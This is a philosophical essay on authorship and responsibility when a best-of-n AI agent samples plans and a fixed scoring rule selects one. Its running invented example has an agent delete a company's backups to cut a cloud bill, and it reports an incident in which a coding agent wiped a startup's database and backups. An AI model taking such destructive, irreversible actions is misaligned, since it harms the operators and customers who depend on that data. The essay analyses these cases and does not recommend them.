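# Who is the author of an AI agent's action when options are sampled at random and a fixed rule selects

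## How an agent that samples plans and scores them reaches an action

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to make plans, call software tools, read the results and act again. Some agents follow the first plan the model produces. A sample-and-select agent instead uses a generator, usually a language model, to draw several candidate plans at random. A fixed scoring rule then gives each plan a number, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of independent draws.

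The designer builds or trains the generator, or sets the scoring rule. The operator, which may be the same company, deploys the agent, gives it a goal and sets its limits, including n. Neither of them writes the plan that the agent carries out or picks it from the list. The generator produces the plan as one random draw among several, and the scoring rule ranks it first. When such a plan does damage, it is hard to say who its author is, meaning the one whose own reasons or standards the action expresses, rather than someone or something that merely helped to cause it. One can make a case for the designer, the operator, the system itself, several of these together, or nobody. Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the outcome comes from the draw and how much from the rule, which can be calculated.

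### Drawing and scoring

Language models give different answers to the same request on different occasions. An agent may therefore solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, but sampling a few more plans may also produce a better one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measured how much selection alone can improve results. A model with frozen parameters wrote between 4 and 40 responses to each question, a second model scored them, and a third graded the selected response. The selected response beat a single response by 7.8 points when there were 4 to choose from, and by 17.2 points when there were 40. The average response stayed about as good as a single response, so the whole gain came from selection.

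*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that plans this way to recover a computer network after a cyberattack. At each stage, a language model proposes N candidate actions (three in the tests), such as cutting an infected server off from the network. The same model then forecasts how much longer the recovery would take after each action. The system selects the candidate with the shortest forecast, which is equivalent to scoring each candidate by its negative forecast time and selecting the highest score. On logs from 25 incidents, the system needed 12.02 actions on average to complete a recovery, compared with 16.21 for the best of three much larger models used without this planning system.

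Unlike a pure sample-and-select agent, the system gives its plan to a human security operator as advice instead of executing it, breaks ties at random, and can decline to choose. When the forecasts for the candidates disagree too much, it collects outside feedback, for instance by trying the action in a digital copy of the network, and then samples again. With the settings that Hammar and colleagues used, the system computes exp(−0.9 × the variance of the forecasts) and abstains if the result is 0.9 or below, so the variance has to stay under about 0.12. If the model gave its forecasts as whole numbers of remaining actions, 5, 5 and 6 would fail, at 0.82. Only a three-way tie would pass, and the random tie-break would then select the action. With decimal forecasts, the rule would decide more often. Whether the rule or chance determines the final choice can therefore depend on a couple of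 constants in the settings.

A scoring rule can be a written formula, such as predicted savings in dollars, or a learned model. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work in which engineers trained a critic on an agent's own attempts to estimate how likely the agent is to finish the task after taking a given action. Bhandari and colleagues instead used a second, off-the-shelf language model. At every turn, their generator proposes four or eight commands, a more capable model reads the list and returns the number of the best one, and the agent runs that command in a terminal. On 89 terminal tasks, the smaller of their two generators succeeded in 47.5 percent of attempts on its own, 52.8 percent with four candidates per turn and 55.2 percent with eight. The larger one succeeded in 73.3 percent on its own, 77.9 percent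 with four and 76.7 percent with eight. Compared with a blind pick from the same candidates, the selecting model also chose more commands that edit files or run tests and fewer that only read.

A second language model used as the selector is only loosely a fixed rule. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) describes two ways of using one. A judge model can see all the candidates together, in random order, and return the number of its pick, or it can score each one separately against a fixed rubric, after which the highest score wins. Only separate scoring gives a candidate a score that does not depend on its rivals. Bhandari and colleagues, who show the selector the whole list, note that its choice may depend on that list and may itself be random. In all these arrangements, the selector chooses among plans but cannot write one. The prompt in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) explicitly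 forbids the selecting model to rewrite the action it selects, and instructs it to weigh progress, correctness, information gain, safety and compliance.

### Cutting a cloud bill

The mathematics is easiest to follow in the strict case, with independent draws and a rule that always gives the same plan the same score. Suppose an operator tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill. The example is invented and its numbers are only an illustration. On each draw the generator produces one of three plans:

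- plan A, resize idle machines, with probability 0.90
- plan B, move data to cheaper storage, with probability 0.09
- plan C, delete the backups, with probability 0.01

The rule scores plans only by predicted savings. Plan C, which deletes the backups, has the highest predicted savings, so it ranks first, followed by B and then A.

The agent carries out A only if all n draws are A, because a single B or C would outscore it. This has probability 0.90^n. The agent carries out B if at least one draw is B and none is C. The probability of drawing no C is 0.99^n, and subtracting the probability that every draw is A leaves 0.99^n − 0.90^n. The agent carries out C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n.

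| Draws (n) | A: resize machines | B: cheaper storage | C: delete backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| 100 | about 0% | 36.6% | 63.4% |

With a single draw, the agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of selecting plan C, the deletion. With 16 draws the chance is about one in seven, and from 69 draws on it is more than half. The generator and the rule are the same in every row of the table; the operator has changed only the number of draws. Plan B's chance of being selected peaks at about 71 percent at 25 draws, then falls as C's continues to rise. Plan A, which the generator proposes nine times out of ten, has almost no chance of being selected with a hundred draws.

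The same reasoning works for any number of plans. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact formula, on the assumptions that no two outputs have the same score and that the number of possible outputs is finite. Take any option, and let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that option, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then selects the option with probability F^n − G^n. For plan B, F is 0.99 and G is 0.90, which returns the expression above. For whatever option scores highest, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, where p is its probability on a single draw, so the agent executes it with probability

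1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance of drawing an option at least once in n tries is at most np, the sum of its chances on each try. For plan C at 16 draws, this limit is 16 percent and the actual chance is 14.9 percent. No option is more likely to be selected than it would be if the rule ranked it first, so the limit holds for every option, whatever its rank.

Selecting among n draws can therefore make an option at most n times as likely as it is on a single draw. Each doubling of probability counts as one bit, so the limit is log2(n) bits, or 4 bits for 16 draws. With 16 draws, plan C becomes 14.9 times as likely, a gain of 3.9 bits, which is close to the limit. Plan B gains 2.9 bits, and plan A loses 2.3 bits.

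The usual measure of how far selection shifts the whole distribution, and not just one option, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages these gains and losses, weighting each plan by how often the agent executes it. Many earlier papers gave its value for n draws as log(n) − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, there are two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. No number of draws can shift that distribution by more than one bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the cloud-bill case at 16 draws, the bound is 2.65 bits and the true shift is 2.08 bits.

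These limits matter for attributing an action. If the generator had produced plan C once in a million draws, sampling sixteen plans could have raised its chance of selection to at most sixteen in a million, whatever the rule. A plan that the generator never produces can never be selected. So if an agent with a modest n often does something, its generator must already have had some tendency to propose it.

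The rule can suppress a plan more strongly than it can promote one. Suppose the designer rewrites the rule so that plan C, deleting the backups, ranks last and B still ranks ahead of A. The agent now selects C only if all 16 draws are C, which has a probability of 0.01^16, or 1 in 10^32. It selects B in about 78 percent of runs and A in about 22 percent. The unchanged generator still proposes deleting the backups at least once in 14.9 percent of runs, but the agent almost never does it.

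### Where the probabilities come from, and what the seed does

The figures 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 depend partly on the generator's settings. A language model writes a plan one token, or small unit of text, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature makes those probabilities more even when raised and less even when lowered. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps, of which denying the customer's request is the least likely. The probability of denial is about 0.1 percent at temperature 0.5, 1.9 percent at temperature 1 and 7.9 percent at temperature 2. If a scoring rule ranked denial highest, best-of-16 would deny the request in roughly 1, 26 and 73 percent of runs, respectively.

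Another common setting, top-p, discards the unlikely tail before drawing. It keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens that together reach a threshold and sets everything else to zero. Bhandari and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95. If the three cloud-bill plans parted ways at a single token, A and B together would already reach 0.99, and that setting would strike out C altogether. No number of draws could then bring it back. (In practice plans diverge over many tokens, so the effect is less clean.)

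The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like random draws for practical purposes. The algorithm starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws, provided the program uses the generated numbers in the same order.

The plans for the cloud bill can be placed on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from lowest score to highest. Plan A covers 0 to 0.90, plan B covers 0.90 to 0.99, and plan C covers 0.99 to 1. Each draw is a number on this line, and only the largest of the sixteen numbers matters because the plans are in order of score. If that number is 0.99 or above, the agent deletes the backups. Before anyone fixes the seed, the chance of this is 14.9 percent. Once the seed is fixed, it determines all sixteen numbers and therefore the action. Beirami and colleagues use the same picture to prove their formula.

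Hydari and Iqbal describe a model's output with two equations. The first treats the output as a sample from a probability distribution. The second treats it as an ordinary function of its inputs, and applies once the state of the pseudo-random generator, the model's weights, the input, the sampling procedure and the numerical conditions of the computation are all fixed. They compare this to a simulation in physics or finance, which is described in terms of probabilities even though any run with a known seed can be reproduced exactly. In a demonstration in their tutorial, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, an early language model, start from the same seed on an ordinary processor and sample forty tokens each, and the two texts should match token for token. In deployment, a rerun may still differ because fixing the seed does not keep a live database or a shared server unchanged.

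So roughly 14.9 percent of seeds lead to plan C, but that figure doesn't describe a particular run once its seed is known. If the operator's software reset the seed to the same value before every draw, with all other conditions fixed, the agent would get the same plan sixteen times, and best-of-16 would amount to a single draw.

Someone who enters 12345 as the seed may cause the agent to delete the backups, when 12346 would have led it to keep them. It would still be odd to call that person the author of the deletion, since their choice of number had nothing to do with backups.

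### Four things people mean by responsibility

Suppose the agent has run and the backups are gone. "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from answering one and assuming the others are settled.

It can mean "Who or what caused this?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which agency is almost everywhere, because anything that enters into causal relations acts on something else. In that sense the generator, the rule, the seed, the choice of n and the storage service that accepted the command all did it. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported a real incident with the same outcome as plan C. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms, together with its recent backups, in a single call to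 the cloud provider. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent drew several plans and scored them, so the case is little evidence about that mechanism, but it does show how many causes one action can have. The founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the surroundings than on the model: the provider's interface asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the data, and the access tokens carried broad permissions. Without any one of these, the damage would probably have been smaller.

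Intending is narrower. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that the same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. If you turn on a light and this alerts a burglar, there is only one event on their view, which you intended as turning on the light but not as alerting anyone. The operator in the cloud-bill example meant to cut the bill. If it never occurred to the operator that the agent might touch the backups, the operator did not intend their deletion, even though that is how the bill came down. Whether the system intended it is harder to settle. The standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, requires desires, beliefs and intentions that cause the action in the right way, and it is far from obvious that a table of predicted savings amounts to any of these. The law uses its own meanings of intent.

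Authorship concerns whose reasons or standards the action expresses. A secretary may intentionally type a letter of dismissal, but if the manager made the decision, the dismissal is the manager's. Philosophers disagree about what makes an action somebody's own in this sense. Harry Frankfurt appealed to second-order desires, holding that a person identifies with a motive by wanting to have it and to be moved by it. David Velleman thought that people can disown almost any motive, and that the desire to act in accordance with reasons is the one that can fill the agent's role. Michael Bratman appealed to standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Alfred Mele objects to Velleman that no desire can fill the agent's role, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do not. Of these proposals, a scoring rule most resembles Bratman's policies, since it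 fixes in advance what counts in favour of a plan. The resemblance does not show whose policy it is, and a defender of Mele's view could add that a rule can no more act than a desire can.

Accountability means having to answer for an action and bear its consequences, whether or not one is its author. When the PocketOS data vanished, Crane spent hours with customers, rebuilding their bookings from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. His company had been keeping those records for them, so he owed them that work whether the deletion was the model's action, the cloud provider's, his own or nobody's. Similarly, the company with the cloud bill could accept every claim over the lost backups without settling who authored their deletion.

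## The view that the system itself is the author

Anyone who calls the cloud-bill agent the author of the deletion is claiming that deleting the backups expressed the agent's own reasons or standards. The best arguments for this come from the debate about free will, in which philosophers ask what makes a decision someone's own. Some hold that chance only supplies the options, so whatever picks among them is the real chooser. Others think chance is irrelevant, and that a fully deterministic machine can choose if it considers alternatives in the right way.

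### Chance proposes, the agent chooses

Doyle (2013), in *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will*, presents the standard argument against free will as a dilemma. If determinism is true, causes from before our birth settle our decisions and we are not free. If it is false, our decisions are random and we are not responsible for them. A two-stage model is meant to avoid this dilemma by having chance generate the possibilities first, after which the person's character and motives settle which one to act on.

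Doyle (2010), in *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, credits William James with the first such model. In an 1884 lecture, James asked Harvard divinity students to consider his walk home, which could take him along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He then imagined being returned to the door ten minutes earlier, with everything exactly as before, and taking the other street. (Later philosophers turned such reruns into an argument that the outcome is only luck.) James doubted that any onlooker could tell which of the two walks had been impossible from the start. Doyle takes from the lecture the idea that chance first makes alternatives available and the person then consents to one of them.

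James's example of the two streets fits this reading rather badly. Both streets are available to him on both occasions and only his choice differs, so the choice is the only thing left open. A fixed scoring rule, by contrast, picks the same winner from the same list every time, ties aside. Other passages that Doyle quotes come closer to a sample-and-select agent. In 1880 James wrote that new ideas begin as random images and "accidental out-births of spontaneous variation" in the brain, much as Darwin's variations arise by chance before the environment preserves or destroys them. In *The Principles of Psychology* he held that we learn what we can do from movements that first happened at random or by reflex. These movements leave an image in memory, and after that we can want and will them.

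The mathematician Henri Poincaré described what the choosing involves in a 1908 lecture on mathematical invention. He thought that ideas combine unconsciously in great numbers, that nearly all the combinations are useless, and that to invent is to pick out the few worth having. In his account, a sense of mathematical elegance does most of this picking before anything reaches the conscious mind. He also thought that earlier conscious work decides which ideas start moving at all, so chance combines material the inventor has already selected. This supports the view that the system is the author. If Poincaré is right about inventors, a tendency to propose some plans and not others can be part of what makes the result one's own, and the cloud-bill agent's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 would belong to its character along with its scoring rule.

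Daniel Dennett brought the model into the modern debate with "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want" (1978). Libertarians here are people who think that free will exists and that determinism would rule it out. Dennett offered them a generator of considerations whose output is partly undetermined. The person rejects some considerations as irrelevant and reasons from the rest, which explain the decision. Someone weighing two job offers may decide before thinking of a further point that would have changed her mind, and it may be pure chance that she didn't think of it. But she used her intelligence to select and weigh the considerations that did occur to her, and she decided when to stop thinking.

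Dennett's chance process produces single considerations, which the person still has to work into a decision, whereas the generator in best-of-n produces complete plans. The operator, not the agent, also decides when the cloud-bill agent has considered enough, by setting n. So if the scoring rule alone represents the agent, the agent's share is smaller than the one Dennett reserved for his deliberator. Counting the generator as part of the agent restores some of it.

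Dennett did not endorse his own model. According to Doyle, he could not see where in the brain quantum events could plausibly occur at just the right moment. Information Philosopher's *Objections to Two-Stage Models* reports that other inventors of such models had similar doubts. Most could not see how to reconcile randomness with the determinism that responsibility seems to need. One of them, the physicist Arthur Holly Compton, thought that a person's freedom might be visible only from the inside, and that an outside observer would see the person's actions as determined.

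Doyle thinks that confining chance to the first stage removes the difficulty. Once the options exist, the person's reasons, motives and feelings bring about the decision, and nothing random comes between the motives and the act. The person's motives therefore always explain why they chose one option that came to mind over another. The options did not exist until chance produced them, so nobody could have predicted the decision long before from the state of the world. Doyle requires only "adequate" determinism in the second stage, meaning that some randomness may remain as long as it makes no statistical difference.

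A fixed scoring rule more than meets Doyle's standard of adequate determinism, because it leaves no randomness in the selection. A language model acting as selector, such as the one Bhandari and colleagues used, meets the standard only if it would nearly always pick the same candidate from the same list. Pseudo-random draws in the generator don't break the chain of earlier causes in the way Doyle wants, though a seed taken from physical noise might. The source of the generator's randomness affects whether the agent is free in his sense, but not his reason for thinking that the selection stage can carry responsibility.

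The cloud-bill agent probably doesn't have what Doyle calls free will, because he doesn't attribute it to a bacterium that acts in the same two stages, chance followed by evaluation. *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella one way and tumbles into a random new direction by rotating them the other way. If its sensors register more food ahead, it keeps swimming, and if not it tumbles again. Doyle grants the bacterium only "behavioral freedom" and reserves free will for animals with a richer way of selecting. He lists how selection grew richer: by instinct, with criteria that come from the genes; by learning; by predicting consequences; and by conscious reflection on values.

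The cloud-bill agent's scoring rule uses forecasts, which puts the agent well above the bacterium. But its one criterion, savings, is as fixed as an animal's instinct, and no part of the agent can judge whether the savings are worth losing the backups. Doyle's human chooser can also reject every option and think again, whereas plain best-of-n always carries out one of its candidates, even if all sixteen are terrible. The recovery planner of Hammar and colleagues can decline to choose and sample again, so on this point it is closer to Doyle's picture than most agents of its kind.

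### Choosing without chance

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, thought that a machine could have free will with no randomness anywhere. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits the mechanism that determines action into two parts. One part computes the possible actions and their consequences. The other decides which action is most preferable and does it. For an actor facing two actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s, the deciding part is a single line:

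Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise a2.

Here Result(a1, s) is the situation that would follow if the actor did a1. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he has more money. One action leaves him with 2 million dollars and the other with 1 million, so it follows logically that he takes the first. The Result function alone leaves the future open because it only gives an outcome for each action, and adding the Choose line determines which action occurs. On this theory, the feeling of having options comes from a deterministic process that uses a branching picture of the future to work out what to do.

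Replace John's wealth with predicted savings, and the formula describes the cloud-bill agent once the candidates are on the list. McCarthy remarks that more actions, or even probabilistic results, would not change the nature of this kind of free will. He does not discuss drawing the options at random, but nothing in the theory seems to forbid it. The theory simply gives the draw no credit, unlike Doyle's. (*Projective simulation*, a scheme for learning agents in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), gives chance a larger part, in random variations on the agent's own memories.)

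McCarthy's test depends on how a system works internally. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing moves has simple free will, but one that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. He suspected that frogs also lack it, because a frog that sees a fly flicks out its tongue without comparing what would follow from catching it and from leaving it alone. If an engineer recorded the cloud-bill agent's choice for every possible list of candidates and replaced the scoring with that record, the agent would behave exactly as before but, by this test, lose its free will. That is an odd result for anyone asking who deleted the backups, though it does mean that someone can settle the question by examining the program.

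In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) gives a meaning to the claim that a machine could have done otherwise. He defines what a component of a larger machine can do by imagining its output wires cut and replaced with free inputs. If some sequence of signals on those wires would bring about a result, the component can bring it about, whatever it actually does. By this definition, the cloud-bill agent can delete the backups if its access permissions allow the command, even if its generator would never propose it. It can also leave them alone, even on a run whose seed guarantees the deletion. The definition is broad because it makes ability depend on the agent's position in the world, which the operator largely decides.

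The weak point of this view is what the agent compares. McCarthy allows that a computed result only approximates a real situation, and the cloud-bill agent's approximation contains one number, the money saved. It omits the company's loss of the ability to restore its data. McCarthy observes that an old legal test of insanity, being "unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts", uses essentially his own criteria. By that test, the agent considered one consequence of the deletion but not the one that mattered. A defender can reply that the agent still chose among the plans as it represented them, which is all that anyone ever does. But then the agent authored a cheap storage plan and did not, in any interesting sense, author the loss of data.

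### List's three conditions

The most developed version of the argument is recent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes to judge AI systems by the conditions he applies to people:

- Intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

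List takes the three together as necessary and sufficient for free will. He tests whether a system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way. The method comes from Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. List gives the method a realist reading, taking the success of such explanations as evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence for gravity.

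List argues that a computer can have alternative possibilities even though its present state fixes its next one, because what is possible depends on the level of description. At the level of logic gates, only one thing can happen next. But a description of the system's goals and information fits many different gate-level states, which can lead to different actions, so more than one future is open at that level. List argues that the level that matters for free will is the one at which we explain agents, because explaining a choice already assumes that the agent had options, evaluated them and took one on that basis. He does not require free choices to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, and the choice is still up to him.

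Wright (2022) objects in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* that positions of this type fail to address the traditional problem of free will and leave determinism a worry. The worry applies to a seeded system, because anyone who knows the seed and the rest of the machine's state knows that this run will end in deletion. It may not help much to add that the outcome is open under a description that leaves out the seed. List has to reply that "open" was never a claim about physics, and the two sides more or less disagree about whether that answers the objection or changes the subject.

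List uses two counterfactual tests for causal control. The action must not happen without the mental state, and it must still happen when the mental state is present in other similar circumstances. His intention to vote yes in a committee passes both tests as a cause of his raising his arm. Without the intention, his arm would stay down, and with it, his arm would go up even if small details of the day were different. A particular microscopic state of his brain fails the first test, because his arm would have gone up without exactly that state.

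### Applying the conditions to the cloud-bill agent

Intentional agency is the easiest of the three conditions to meet, at least on List's definitions. He counts an assignment of utility to possible states as a desire, and predicted savings per plan is close to that. A belief is a representation of how things are. The agent needs some representation of which machines are idle and what storage costs, and List cites research suggesting that language models may well hold such representations, since accurate ones help them predict text. He also considers the worry that a model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. Random drawing makes this worse only when candidates make conflicting assumptions about the facts. If one candidate treats the backups as redundant copies and another treats them as the only copies, it is hard to say what the agent believed about them. Proposing plan A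 on one draw and plan C on the next is not inconsistent, since a person may think of both. The desire would also be in the scoring rule and the beliefs mostly in the generator, but this is not a problem for List, because he ascribes free will to the whole system and never to the hardware or to a part.

The agent has alternative possibilities if we leave the seed out of the description. Given only the goal, the tools, the scoring rule and 16 draws, it may carry out any of the three plans. The seed is part of the fine detail that List's coarser level omits. But the description should presumably include the list of candidates if the agent chooses from that list, and the rule then leaves only one outcome, even at the level of goals and options. Martin Luther said that he could do no other. List replies that Luther could have recanted by abandoning his values and was not prepared to, whereas the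 cloud-bill agent cannot abandon its scoring rule.

Whether the system has causal control depends on what is held fixed. If the mental state is taken to be the agent's ranking of plans by savings, replacing it with a ranking that puts deletion last almost eliminates the deletions. But if the savings ranking is kept and only the seed varies, the agent deletes the backups in 14.9 percent of runs. It would take 299 draws to raise that figure to 95 percent. The savings ranking makes the deletion possible but doesn't reliably produce it.

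One could instead describe the action as carrying out the option on the list that saves the most. The savings ranking brings that about in every run, but the other test fails. With deletion ranked last, the agent still carries out the option on its list that saves the most in 85.1 percent of runs, all those in which deletion never came up and B still outranks A.

Both tests give the right result if we hold the list fixed and look only at runs in which it included deletion and something else. The savings ranking then always leads to deletion, and the altered ranking never does. List does say that other things should stay fixed, but fixing the list is what left the agent with a single possible outcome earlier. The agent has alternatives under a coarse description that leaves out the list, but its control over the deletion is then weak. Including the list gives it full control but removes the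 alternatives. The argument for the system's authorship needs both alternatives and full control under the same description.

List can avoid this problem by treating the selected plan, not the standing ranking, as the difference-making state. His own example of such a state is an intention to do a particular thing, and the selected plan is the nearest match in the agent. It passes both tests easily, because the agent deletes the backups once it has selected plan C and would not have deleted them if it had selected another plan. The alternatives can then lie before the draw.

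This defence is rather broad, however, because it also covers an agent that draws one plan and carries it out. That agent also has a selected plan that controls what it does, so by the same reasoning it would have free will without doing any selecting. In *Two intuitions about free will*, List and Rabinowicz argue that free will requires more than a random process picking the action from a set of alternatives. The agent must also endorse the action intentionally, which they argue is compatible with having been able to do otherwise. In the cloud-bill agent, only the scoring rule could provide that endorsement. The case for the system as author therefore depends on whether a high score can count as the agent's endorsement of a plan, and critics who say that sampling and ranking are not choosing will deny that it can.

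### Voyager and the drone

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025), Martela applies List's three conditions to two agents and finds that both meet all of them. Voyager is a real program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Spitenik is an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela focuses on agents that set their own goals, break them into plans and refine their tactics in response to feedback. He says an agent has "functional free will" if we need to postulate free will to understand and predict what it does. He does not claim that either agent is conscious or has "physical free will", which would require its intentions to escape physical causation. List objects to these labels because "functional" may suggest a lesser grade of free will, and because on his account free will exists only at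 the level of agents.

It is unclear how well this argument applies to the cloud-bill agent. The drone is fictional and behaves however Martela stipulates, so it cannot show that explanations without beliefs and goals fail in practice. Voyager is better evidence, because anyone can watch it play and try to predict its behaviour without appealing to beliefs and goals. But Voyager proposes its own next task and rewrites its programs until they work, whereas the cloud-bill agent is given its task and a short formula ranks its rival plans. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's news release on the study, reports Martela's view that the two cases apply broadly to current agents built on language models. Extending them to an agent with a fixed scoring rule needs an argument, because the rule can be explained more simply, without beliefs and goals.

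### The chess program

In 2000, McCarthy described the usual chess program as one that generates the available moves, tries them in turn to get a score for each, and plays the move with the highest score. This is almost a sample-and-select agent, lacking only the random sampling. Few people would call such a program the author of anything, but McCarthy accepted that it has a little free will, while a car has none and a human being has a lot.

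List does not accept this, because a chess program can be described equally well as a function that maps each position on the board to the next, with no mention of choice. Saying that a thermostat "chooses" to switch on the heating likewise adds nothing to the explanation. He therefore ascribes free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than doing without. A system may qualify, as people do, if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations become practically infeasible.

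List notes a weakness in this answer: if stating the mapping from position to position requires mentioning the objective function, then arguably the choice is still there in different words. Even if his answer works for chess, it is hard to apply to the cloud-bill agent, because it would treat the agent's two parts differently. The scoring rule is a short formula, simpler than anything in a chess program. The generator is a language model with perhaps billions of parameters, and no one can explain a plan it writes by following the arithmetic.

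Which part of the system has to be hard to explain depends on the question. If the question is why the agent deleted the backups instead of resizing the machines, when both plans were on its list, the full answer is that deletion had the higher predicted savings. Mentioning beliefs or intentions would not improve that answer. Explaining why deletion was on the list at all requires looking at the generator, and there it may well be best to treat the model as an agent that understands the bill, has noticed what the backups cost and is trying to bring the total down.

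In the invented example, three probabilities and the rule "take the highest" are enough to predict how often the agent will do each thing, without an intentional explanation. List counts such stochastic explanations among the alternatives to intentional ones, along with explanations of heat diffusion, so by his standard the three-plan agent has no free will. But the example is easy to tabulate only because it stipulates three plans and their probabilities. A real generator can write more plans than anyone could list, most of them several steps long and adapted to what the last command returned. Anyone trying to predict those plans would almost certainly start by asking what a competent engineer would try.

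So List's criterion can favour the system's authorship where the agent is realistic, but it places the agency in the supply of options, whereas James, Dennett and Doyle all locate the person's contribution in the selecting and treat the options as raw material. In a sample-and-select agent with a short scoring rule, explaining the selection requires no agent, though explaining the supply might. One can combine supply and selection by insisting, with List, that the whole system acts. The whole then qualifies because its generator is sophisticated, while the rule decides which of the generator's plans are carried out. But given enough draws, the rule nearly always discards the plan the generator proposes most often, so it is strange to call an action the system's own because of the generator's sophistication.

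The case for treating the system as the author is much stronger when the selector is itself a language model. The selecting model in *Agent-Editing World Model*, for instance, weighs several criteria at once, and no simple formula predicts its choices. Both the sampling of options and the selection among them are then hard to explain mechanically, and explaining them by reasons may be the only usable approach.

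This view makes free will depend on how hard a system is to explain, which varies with who is explaining it. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who predict a chess program's moves from its initial electronic state, while a human player can only rule out a few disastrous moves. If researchers learned to read a generator's internal workings as easily as those Martians, List would have less evidence for its agency, even though the generator had not changed. List can reply that explanations are only his evidence for agency, not what agency consists in. The reply is consistent, but it means that an agent might seem to choose merely because nobody yet understands it.

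### Free will without moral responsibility

Even if List's argument succeeded completely, it would not settle whether the system can be blamed. He holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral thought. He suggests that great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack moral agency. List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, so he does not need to decide whether the agent experiences anything. McCarthy went less far than List, setting aside praise and blame as more advanced notions that would require the agent to represent actions or outcomes as good or bad.

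Martela agrees that free will is not sufficient, but he draws a bolder practical conclusion. In Aalto University's account of his view, moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, and developers should give agents a moral compass from the start. But if developers' moral convictions pass into the system, as Martela says they do, a developer who installs the savings ranking strongly influences what the agent later does, and it is hard to see why responsibility should then move to the agent.

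*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to List, warns that developers and institutions may use talk of a system's agency to avoid accountability. It accepts List's conditions as necessary, but says that a system meeting them has functional autonomy. Robust free will, it argues, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in light of what one values. It adds that this presupposes consciousness and the emotions with which people hold each other to account, such as resentment, and concludes that no present AI system qualifies. The claim about consciousness and emotions is debatable, and List would dispute it. The requirement of revisable ends is harder to dismiss when the scoring rule is fixed. The cloud-bill agent can change its plan for saving money whenever it draws a new one, but only its designer can make it stop ranking plans by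 savings.

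## The view that the people behind the system are the authors

Only the designer can change the cloud-bill agent's ranking, which is a good reason to look for the author of the deletion among people. Anyone who takes this view has to show both that the system is not an author and that some person is, because the deletion might have no author at all.

### Keshet's argument against the system

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems built on language models are not proper targets of praise or blame. The paper appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and its argument has five steps:

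1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express its commitments.
2. An agent of that kind needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of that kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

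"Intentionality" here has its philosophical sense of being about something, which has little to do with intending. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought about a dog, and if there is no dog she is mistaken. A thermometer showing 22°C also seems to be about something, but the number means something only to the people who read it, so a thermometer with a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

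Keshet explains commitment by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the deception expresses a stance that she can defend or disown. Similarly, someone who means to keep a promise can tell later whether she kept it and, if she didn't, admit the failure as hers. She couldn't do this if the promise meant nothing to her, which is why Keshet thinks commitment needs intrinsic intentionality. On his account, free will consists in acting for reasons and owning the action. Neither requires chance, so taking the cloud-bill agent's seed from physical noise wouldn't give it free will.

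Step 4 depends on how the models work. They are trained to predict the next token of human text, and Keshet thinks this teaches them how words are used but not what the words refer to. He finds no point during token sampling at which the system endorses or disowns its output. Drawing tokens at random doesn't supply one, he writes, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

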